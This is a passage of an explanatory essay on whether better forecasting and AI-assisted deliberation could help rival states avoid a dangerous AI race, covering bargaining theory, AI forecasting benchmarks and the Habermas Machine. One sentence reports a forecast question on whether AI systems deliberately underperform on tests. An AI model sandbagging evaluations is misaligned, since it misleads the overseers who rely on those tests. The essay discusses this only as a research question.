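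A second cause is that states may be unable to commit themselves to peace. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce promises, neither can trust the other's. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. States can face the same problem when striking first is a large enough advantage. In the territorial dispute, suppose the first state would win 75% of the time if it attacked, but only 45% of the time if its rival did. The first state would need at least 65 to accept peace and its rival at least 45, which adds up to more than there is to divide. Fearon doubts that many wars start in quite this way, and says that even in July 1914 leaders weren't thinking in such stark terms. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike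 advantages leave less room for a deal and so make other problems worse.

Superintelligence could make commitment much harder. The essay on advanced AI estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which developed it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning power that no other country could effectively resist. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises, so rivals would have a reason to attack before it gained the advantage. In the race example, if being left behind were worth −10 instead of 2, a state that believed *p* to be 60% would need to be 86% confident of its rival, up from 62%.

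Of these tools, verification deals most directly with commitment, since it can show that a rival is complying today, though not what the rival would do after winning. The essay mentions two possible remedies: lie detection good enough to test whether leaders mean to honour a treaty, and superintelligent AI that refuses to help its own government overpower other countries. Other governments would have to be sure that such an AI would refuse, which is again part of the alignment problem.

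Fearon's third cause is indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds it less convincing than the others because most disputes involve several issues, so states can trade concessions, and rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem too, since states could toss a coin for the throne but the loser might go to war anyway. Negotiation tools could help by searching for trades across many issues. Fearon also thinks that domestic politics often makes a stake effectively indivisible. In those cases, a deliberation tool might show leaders that their public would accept more compromise than they had assumed.

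Fearon is concerned with what each state knows that the other doesn't, but two governments in an AI race may both be wrong about *p*. Forecasters are best suited to correcting that shared ignorance. If they showed both governments that *p* was above 1/2, the two might coordinate fairly easily, because Fearon thinks states in a pure assurance game should be able to settle it by talking. But a government that privately believes *p* is 20% would gain if its rival paused, so it has an incentive to claim to be alarmed.

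### People who would take the gamble

Hardly anyone wants the world to end, but some people would accept a chance of it in return for something else. Douglas listed this among the challenges in 2025, giving the example of people who would rather "throw the dice" on AI research that might produce cures in time to save them or their families, even at a substantial risk from misaligned AI. His July 2026 post, *Epistemics and Coordination: It's complicated!*, is warier but still supports the general approach. It adds the example of people who most want their own country to win, but would prefer annihilation to an enemy's victory.

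Better information may not change such people's minds. A leader who values a joint pause at 3 instead of 5, because it delays medical progress, would prefer a joint race until *p* reaches 50% and be tempted to race alone until it reaches 70%. A leader who values the pause at 5 but winning at 30 would be tempted to race alone until *p* passes 83%.

Some of them may be open to a bargain. One reader of the 2026 post expected older people to lobby hard against any long delay and suggested paying them for the extra risk of dying before the new medicine arrived. Douglas says some people, with this problem in mind, have already tried to speed up AI for healthcare ahead of other AI. Another reader hoped that most partisans act out of fear and loyalty, and would accept living alongside their opponents if they felt safe. Douglas agrees that bargaining can help somewhat, but not much for a person whose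 parents are getting older and sicker. He also points out that people who benefit from the present arrangement will notice attempts to change it and resist.

This objection weakens the step from "almost nobody wants the world to end" to "catastrophe would come from a failure", because people might risk a catastrophe with a fair idea of the odds. That would still be a failure of coordination in one sense, since they would impose the risk on everybody else. But to prevent it, a society would need the power to stop them as well as good arguments.

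### What nobody understands yet

Another reader thought that Douglas's second step left out much of what can go wrong. People might not understand something important in time. For example, if the first AI able to prove a certain famous mathematical conjecture would by default destroy the solar system, people would need to know that beforehand. They might also neglect the right kinds of philosophy and science, or understand the facts but be confused about the ethics. Or it may just be extremely hard to predict what will happen once certain processes start. The reader said that all of this could be called "poor epistemics", but that the label understates the importance of understanding.

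Douglas accepted most of this. He called "epistemics" a big stretch as a name for everything he had in mind and said he was confused about how to divide up the subject. But he still thought there was something narrower than getting better at everything.

When a society knows that it doesn't understand something, the sensible action is often to wait. Missing science is therefore less of a threat to a society that can coordinate well enough to wait. It is more of a threat if AI has to supply the science. A commenter on the essay *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* asks whether AI can learn to reason well in fields with little data without a large increase in its general capability. If it can't, work on better AI advice also brings dangerous AI closer, and might succeed before alignment researchers are ready.

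### A threshold or an endless task?

The reader who raised the missing science also guessed that the threshold claim is false. In this reader's view, improving a society's knowledge, coordination and institutions is "an infinite endeavor", and no level of them is permanently high enough. A society might reach a point where it could be fairly confident about a very long future, but only if it kept improving its methods.

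Douglas agreed, and replied that the feasible goal is a tipping point past which a society can keep solving new problems. He also thinks there is a point at which a society becomes sensible enough to give further improvement the priority it deserves. This claim is more believable than the original but weaker, because safety is no longer permanent and depends on improvement keeping up with new dangers. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1% a year, a society would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the risk started there and halved every ten years, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%. A tipping point is therefore enough if the risk then falls quickly, but not if it stays constant.

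One reader feared that the coordination needed to avoid catastrophe would turn people into something close to drones in a hive. Douglas thought this possible but unlikely, because society has to prevent only a fairly small number of things unless the world is extremely vulnerable. He does expect that some concentration of power will be needed, and hopes that technology will reduce how much individual liberty people lose as a result.

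Another reader asked why the result wouldn't be a few well-coordinated, internally peaceful factions, each wrong about something crucial and all "at each other's throats". Nobody in the discussion answered. The worry seems serious, because tools that make each state better informed and more united don't necessarily make states better at dealing with each other, which is the ability missing in the race example.

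### Are institutions easier to align than AI?

Douglas himself suggests that this route may run into a "civilizational alignment problem". Alignment researchers want AI systems that accept correction, can be supervised by people who know less than the systems do, and don't develop inner parts with goals of their own. People want much the same from a central bank or an army, and after centuries of practice they are still, as Douglas puts it, "less than perfect" at getting it. A society would also need governments strong enough to stop dangerous uses of technology, and enough democratic oversight to keep those governments from becoming permanent dictatorships.

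One reader objected that people control their institutions rather well. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, pursues maximum employment and stable prices within legal and ethical limits. It sometimes makes mistakes, but not ones that destroy the world. If somebody built an AI that could replace the Federal Reserve and behaved as well, people would say that alignment had been solved. An institution should therefore be compared with a future AI that has the same abilities, not with today's much weaker models.

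The same reader accepted that institutions might still be harder to align, for other reasons. Researchers can't look inside an institution as they can inside a model, since it consists partly of human brains. They also can't copy it to run tests, or adjust its behaviour in small steps as they do when training an AI. The most powerful institutions already exist and can resist reform. But the reader had misread the post. Douglas meant only that institutions pose similar problems, and he isn't sure which are harder.

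Douglas doesn't think aligned AI would remove the difficulty, though. If an aligned AI ran the Federal Reserve, somebody would have to decide what it should be aligned to. If it were aligned to an institution, the original problem would return. If it were aligned to some combination of everyone's preferences, perhaps together with what is actually good, working that out would be another hard problem. In 2026 one of his readers argued that making the public reasonable is far harder than aligning AI, and preferred to work on the executive branch and individual members of Congress. Douglas wasn't sure. He replied that "reasonable enough" may be easier to reach than "aligned enough", and he thinks people have hardly tried to make the public more reasonable, partly because so few have been available to do the work. He also wants to keep democratic oversight in the plan even though it makes the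 task larger, and would accept a somewhat higher risk of disaster to avoid even a brief near-dictatorship.

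## How well does AI forecast, and do forecasts change decisions?

In the race example, two governments could escape a prisoner's dilemma if a forecasting system accurately estimated the risk of catastrophe and both believed the estimate. AI systems can now forecast the next few months of politics and economics about as well as very good human forecasters. Estimating the risk of an AI race is a different task, because the race would happen only once and there are no earlier ones to learn from.

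### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are large language models, the type of AI behind ordinary chatbots, inside a program that leads them through a research process. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It works in four steps:

1. Ten AI agents research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches of the news and uses what it finds to decide what to look up next.
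2. Each agent gives a probability, and the program averages them.
3. A supervising agent compares the ten arguments and looks for disagreements, for instance over how often similar events have happened in the past. It runs more searches to settle them. Its new estimate replaces the average only if it reports high confidence in the change.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50%, because language models hedge too much. With the setting the developers chose, 60% becomes about 67% and 80% becomes about 92%.

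Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event really has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, while an overconfident 95% scores about 0.18.

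A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. To score well, a forecaster also has to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events on a list happen, somebody who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%.

On one set of 498 questions, a single run of Bridgewater's system scored 0.1182 (lower is better), and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. Adding a supervisor that read the ten forecasts and could search for more information improved the score to 0.1125, and the finished system scored 0.1076. A supervisor that couldn't search did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

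### Keeping the answers out

Those 498 questions were about events that had already happened when the developers ran the test. Testing on past events produces many results quickly. But a model may have learned the outcomes in training, and telling it to ignore them doesn't work, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field by the forecasting website Metaculus.

An AI agent can also find the answer by searching. Suppose a developer asks an agent to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. The agent searches for analysis of Google's share price and finds an article that mentions the December price. This can happen even when the developer has set a cut-off date for the search, because it is hard to tell when a page was written or last updated.

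Alur and colleagues used another model to look for leaks and checked 502 of its judgements by hand. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the cut-off. Removing everything the model had flagged changed the score of a simpler version of their system only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and instead assuming a 50% forecast on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. These changes are much smaller than the differences between good and mediocre forecasters. The Metaculus review describes this as the most careful of the studies that claim to match top humans on past events, but doesn't accept any of them as conclusive. Forecasts on questions whose answers aren't yet known are the safest evidence.

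### Has AI caught up with the best people?

Superforecasters are people with a record of forecasting far better than most. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, they could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Mellers advises, runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison between superforecasters and AI. Half of a system's score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price implies a probability.

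Bridgewater's developers tested their system on ForecastBench questions, on a harder set from a busy prediction market, and on 64 markets that were still open when it made its forecasts. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Questions | Superforecasters | Market price | AIA Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.1110 | – | 0.1076 |
| ForecastBench, later set of 602 | 0.1152 | – | 0.1099 |
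| ForecastBench, 76 market questions | 0.0740 | 0.0965 | 0.0753 |
| Busy prediction market, 1,610 questions | – | 0.1106 | 0.1258 |
| Markets still open, 64 questions | – | 0.1111 | 0.1002 |

The system's accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' but worse than the market's on the harder set. The 1,610 questions in that set come from only 322 markets, each sampled at five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 separate questions would. The live test is too small to show whether the system or the market is more accurate. The system depended heavily on search in that test, and without it scored 0.3609, worse than always answering 50%.

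ForecastBench's rankings took longer to reach the same point. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081. By July 2026, several systems had caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

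But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that they worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team. The company also thinks many "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, have little to do with what governments ask. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

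Another concern is that entrants may copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows them. One earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given. No entrant, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat the price after a correction for the number of comparisons. For a government's questions about an AI race, there would often be no market price to copy. Bridgewater's system seems to have some skill of its own, since it scored 0.085 on the 76 market questions without being shown prices, against 0.096 for the prices themselves.

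Metaculus ran a cleaner test between January and April 2026. Ten of its professional forecasters and a set of AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the systems couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. All the questions had resolved by May. The AI team finished 1.25 points behind the professionals on Metaculus's scale, where zero means a tie, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In a similar contest a year earlier, it had been 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

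In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and luck matters a lot over the fifty or so questions in a typical Cup.

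Scott Alexander reviewed the field on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, before that win. He concluded that the best people and the best AI systems were too close to rank, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. He asked two commercial systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7%, Preseen's estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040.

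It is also unclear how much better than people AI could become at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams on geopolitical events, because much of what happens depends on chance and people are already close to the limit. Alexander says he hasn't found a decisive answer and expects the question to be settled within two years. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI's main contribution will be to make good forecasts cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes.

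### New technologies and rare disasters

The Cup covers only four months at a time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers also skew towards the shortest horizons. The collective-judgement route requires forecasts years or decades ahead, often involving technologies that don't exist yet.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives two reasons why skill at short-term forecasting might not carry over to long-term forecasting. Forecasters can't practise on questions that take ten years to answer. They may also pick up habits that work over weeks but fail over decades, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. Metaculus builds the same habit into its own AI forecasters by telling them that "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice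 is sensible for forecasting a central bank's next meeting, but could be badly wrong for forecasting ten years of AI research.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Cup. An AI did win, so their forecast received a Brier score of 0.72.

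Some experts told Alexander that this may be bad luck, since advances in AI tend to come together and a forecaster who misses one will miss the others. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from how often something has happened and adjusting slightly, works unusually badly for AI. The experts also said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because it just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

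There is also limited evidence on how well people forecast catastrophic risks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to discuss threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Those questions were about developments over three years, not the catastrophes themselves.

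Bad forecasters are also harder to identify when events are rare. Suppose a type of disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster correctly says 3% every year while another says 1%. In each year without a disaster, the one who says 1% gets a slightly better score. There is about a 54% chance of twenty years without a disaster, which would leave the worse forecaster ahead. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take more than a thousand independent questions of this kind, and if an extinction-level disaster happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

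### What would happen if we paused?

A government choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each one. If it pauses AI development, forecasters can never check what they predicted would happen if it raced ahead. Similarly, if a forecast of disaster persuades two rival governments to stop, it looks like a false alarm to anyone who doubted it.

Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Compared with a race, a pause halves the risk of catastrophe, from 30% to 15% in a dangerous world and from 2% to 1% in a safe one. Governments can partly tell which world they are in, so they pause in 80% of dangerous worlds and only 10% of safe ones. Catastrophe then follows about 13% of the time in worlds with a pause and about 7% of the time in worlds with a race.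 A minister who takes these correct forecasts as advice will choose to race, even though a pause would halve the risk.

The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the two policies in the same world. Alexander describes one way to build it from conditional forecasts, in which the AI makes a forecast under each policy for every combination of the relevant background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. FutureSearch has offered causal forecasts since seeing a draft of his July review. Its customers have to trust the results, though, because no study has shown how well such methods work.

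When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on plain conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement. They think the systems are still behind top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether the systems are better than an average smart person.

Researchers can score causal forecasts in a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. An AI forecaster gets a report on the state of a game and predicts what happens later, and the researchers then continue the game to check. They can also run the game twice from the same point with one thing changed, to see what the change caused, or produce enough rare disasters to score forecasts of them. These tests could reveal whether a system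 confuses causes with coincidences, but they can't show that a system good at Freeciv understands real governments.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to make long-term questions more manageable by finding nearer events that bear on them. Between 2022 and 2023 its researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly AI specialists, to build "conditional trees", which link early developments to later risks. If a forecaster thinks an event by 2030 would double the danger from AI, others can check whether the event happens, though its link to the danger remains a matter of judgement.

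### People working with AI forecasters

A decision-maker might benefit from an AI forecaster without following it blindly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues with 991 people, in which those who had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts that were 24–28% more accurate. That model is much weaker than today's. Top human forecasters now routinely use AI for research, so contests between people and machines are less clear-cut than they look.

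As AI improves, it becomes less clear what people add to its forecasts. On the harder set of market questions, Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with the market price, giving the AI about a third of the weight. The combination scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the market and 0.126 for the AI (lower is better). But on the 76 ForecastBench market questions, adding the market price made the AI's forecasts slightly worse. The market therefore improved the forecasts on the questions where it was already strong, though some of its traders may have been using AI.

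Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, consults the company's AI as he would another professional. He thinks people still forecast better than AI when looking several years ahead. If he's right, people would be most useful on the long-range questions that matter most here, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test his view.

### Do officials listen?

American intelligence agencies funded the tournament that made superforecasters famous, and British officials have an internal forecasting platform called the Cosmic Bazaar. Mantic has also worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. These examples show that officials ask for forecasts and sometimes pay for them, but they are much weaker evidence that officials act on them. A convincing test would give a forecast to some officials and not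 to others, and compare their decisions.

*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a 2024 post, suggests one reason why forecasts might not change decisions. Crowd forecasts often give a number without sources or reasoning, which the post reports puts off academics, journalists and executives. AI can help because it can explain every step. FutureSearch's system, for example, listed 212 sources for a question about colds.

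Explanations may not be enough to make people act on accurate forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that the main difficulty may now be working out how to use such forecasts. Alexander is especially pessimistic about politicians. He doubts that one more expert will change much, because governments already adopt policies that hardly any honest expert supports. He also sees well-informed people repeat claims that a moment with a chatbot would correct. He hopes AI forecasters will build a reputation over many years by being right when it matters. That would take longer than the change in AI 2040, where advisers help win support for a huge citizen's dividend within a few years.

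Alexander's own reaction shows how hard this could be. He asked the two commercial systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His movement is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his view.

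He may well be right about the systems' limits, because we know little about their long-term accuracy. But a minister could dismiss any unwelcome forecast about AI in the same way. The 1% is also not a reason to give up, because it doesn't measure how much a serious effort would improve the chances. A large campaign that raised the probability from 1% to 5% might be worth a great deal.

### Public forecasts made by AI

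In a 2026 proposal aimed at several of these problems, FutureSearch argues that prediction markets do little for important public decisions, because traders bet on whatever attracts money and have no reason to explain themselves. It suggests that AI could instead produce probabilities for everyone to use, on questions such as how a race between AI companies would end, or whether AI will give good long-term advice before it can transform the world.

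The AI systems would work like a research institute, dividing up a hard question, checking each other's findings and keeping the results for later use. Readers could trace each claim to its source and see which searches had failed to find contrary evidence. Other AI systems would look for public arguments where a forecast might help and bring the forecast to people's attention. Grants would pay for the work, so nobody would have to please customers or traders.

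A small experiment tested whether current models could do the main tasks. The developer started with twelve broad questions about AI strategy and had models turn them into specific ones. The developer then chose the three most promising specific questions for each broad question, had another model break these 36 into research questions, and picked five sets of research questions for AI agents to investigate and turn into forecasts.

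The developer rated the models 9 out of 10 for finding important questions, 7 for research and 6.5 for forecasting from the evidence, where 5 meant that the task still needed a lot of special engineering. Some specific questions were about outdated models or had deadlines too soon to be interesting. In one forecast, about whether AI systems would deliberately underperform on tests, the model gave too much weight to a British government study that had found no natural examples in about 3,000 records.

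These marks come from one person and cover only a selection of the best results, and the outcomes of the forecasts aren't known yet. The experiment suggests that AI can already do much of the research for a public forecasting service, with a person guiding it. Nobody has yet tested whether officials or AI companies change their plans when shown its forecasts.

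## Can AI help large groups deliberate and agree on facts?

Governments can use forecasts to estimate what a policy would do, but to find out whether the public would accept it, they need to learn what people want after hearing each other's reasons. Those people also need to agree on some of the facts. In experiments, AI has helped small groups find common ground. On the social network X, an algorithm picks out factual corrections that political opponents both endorse. There is much less evidence that these tools change what governments do.

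### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known experiment used Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British participants, usually in groups of five who never spoke to each other. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, it works like this:

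1. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Participants then see the leading drafts and rank them themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
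5. Participants criticise the winning statement in private. The machine produces revised statements in the same way, and the group votes again.

The voting rule has to handle near-duplicate statements. Suppose three of the five participants would lower the voting age for local elections only, and the model has written three similar wordings of that compromise. If each of the three prefers a different wording and the other two participants both choose a rival statement, the rival wins if only first choices count. The Habermas Machine uses a ranked-choice rule that compares statements in pairs. Since all three supporters prefer any version of the compromise to the rival, each version beats it by three votes to two, and one of them wins.

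The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that this simulated election, rather than the drafting, was mainly responsible for statements that people strongly endorsed.

### Did it help people agree?

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member in each to mediate. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

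The human mediators were amateurs, so we can infer little from the result about how the machine would compare with professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine was clearly faster, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

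The researchers also measured whether people's opinions moved closer together. Their index is the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. After deliberation, the index rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three main samples, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement didn't rise.

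So mediation had an effect that reading other people's opinions alone did not. It may not have needed AI, however, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. Participants usually didn't notice a change in themselves, saying in 60% of rounds that their view had stayed the same.

A mediator that looks for agreement might favour the majority. Tessler and colleagues estimated from the text how much weight each side received. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and got 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the criticism. People's opinions, however, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so a dissenter's objection could appear in the final text even as fewer people agreed with them.

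In April and May 2023, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Participants' views on Brexit changed little. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements from the AI had caused the shifts.

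But the assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group is misinformed, the group statement may be too. The new majority on asylum shows what participants thought after considering one another's opinions. They may think differently after hearing the evidence.

### From five people to thousands

The experiment tested groups of no more than five, while a national consultation might involve thousands. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), that a system seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. It might also invent opinions that nobody expressed, and a person would struggle to check a summary of 1,000 contributions.

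One proposal is to work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and an AI would look for common ground at each table. It would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements produced at each level.

This makes checking easier, but the result can depend on who sits together. If each level simply followed its majority, a faction would need six of the ten people at a table, six of the ten tables in a cluster and six of the ten clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000, to control the final statement. Random seating would make that very unlikely, and the Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than a plain majority vote does. But if organisers grouped people by neighbourhood or party, about a fifth of the participants could still, in principle, control the statement. This kind of layered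 deliberation still needs testing with real groups.

Participants' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that however many opinions an AI mediator can process, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save a lot of effort, but in DeepMind's experiment people changed their minds while doing the reading and writing themselves. A citizen whose representative has been persuaded may still hold their old opinion and reject the result.

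### Objections and later tests

Some critics question whether deliberation should aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. On Volpe's reading, Habermas didn't want people to steer their discussions towards consensus, so a system built to maximise endorsement may interfere with their freedom to reason together. DeepMind's researchers answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. A government about to negotiate with a rival might find an accurate account of its public's divisions more useful than a statement everyone can accept.

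The approval ratings may also depend on what participants believed about the AI. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that people may have trusted the statements because they thought the system was objective, without understanding that its designers had chosen the voting rule and the training. But in the survey behind *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), respondents were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. The effect was strongest among people already sceptical of AI, so advertising the use of AI in a consultation might deter many of them from joining. Most respondents had probably never tried such a system, though, and experience might change their minds.

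A technical re-test was less favourable to the Habermas Machine. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared a version of it with a simpler method that generates several statements and keeps the highest-scoring one. The simpler method did better however many drafts each could choose from, and giving the Habermas Machine more drafts brought no clear improvement. But language models, not people, did the scoring, and both methods used a small general-purpose model. Tessler and colleagues had found that their specially trained models outperformed even a much larger general-purpose one, so the re-test results may reflect the version tested more than the original.

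Better evidence from human participants supports a more modest use of automation. Stanford's online platform lets groups of 8 to 15 talk by video without a human moderator. The software manages the queue of speakers, keeps the group to its agenda and privately encourages quiet people to speak, sometimes suggesting an argument that the group has neglected. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people had used the platform by 2025. It also describes a trial in Finland that randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, to meet by ordinary video chat with a human moderator, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A second trial, held in Nepal with audio only, had mostly similar results.

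Gelauff and his co-authors developed the platform, and both trials were still under review when they wrote. If the results hold up, governments could run far more deliberations for the same money, because they wouldn't have to pay for travel, venues and trained moderators. Participants would miss out on the conversations over coffee and meals, which the developers say they haven't been able to reproduce online.

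### What did governments do with the results?

Most public consultations that use AI have used something simpler than the Habermas Machine. Polis, an open-source program, asks people to submit short statements and vote on each other's. It then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support in several groups. Polis can run without a language model, though organisers now often use one to summarise the results.

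Taiwan provides the best-known example of a consultation that affected policy. In 2015 vTaiwan, a joint project of volunteers and officials, used Polis to discuss whether Uber should be allowed to operate. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on a good deal. According to Audrey Tang, who helped run the process and later became digital minister, the government promised in 2016 to introduce rules based on those points: app-based taxis would not have to be painted yellow, but they could not undercut the meter and would have to pay tax. The consultation had two advantages that one on AI might lack: officials had agreed to take part from the start, and the question was narrow enough to settle with a regulation.

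Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky, ran a much larger consultation. According to *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times in 33 days, about 131 times each. They contributed around 4,000 ideas about what the area should be like in 2050. Google's Sensemaker, which uses a language model, sorted these into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports a survey in which 83% of residents expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. Google is advertising its own product there, and residents answered before they had seen the plan.

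About a hundred volunteers, who had already been working on the county's future, then combined the results with their own ideas. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which sets nine priorities, went to the county's governing body in April 2026. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) calls it the basis for a new comprehensive plan. One priority includes developing the riverfront. The head of the county government had told Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that more than 80% of the response to this idea was positive.

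The consultation did reach an official document, but it's harder to tell whether it changed the contents. Local leaders might have recommended a better riverfront anyway, and residents didn't have to choose between it and, for example, lower taxes. Participants were volunteers and made up about 5% of the county's population. The plan recommends five-year cycles with measurable targets, which should make it possible to see which ideas receive money.

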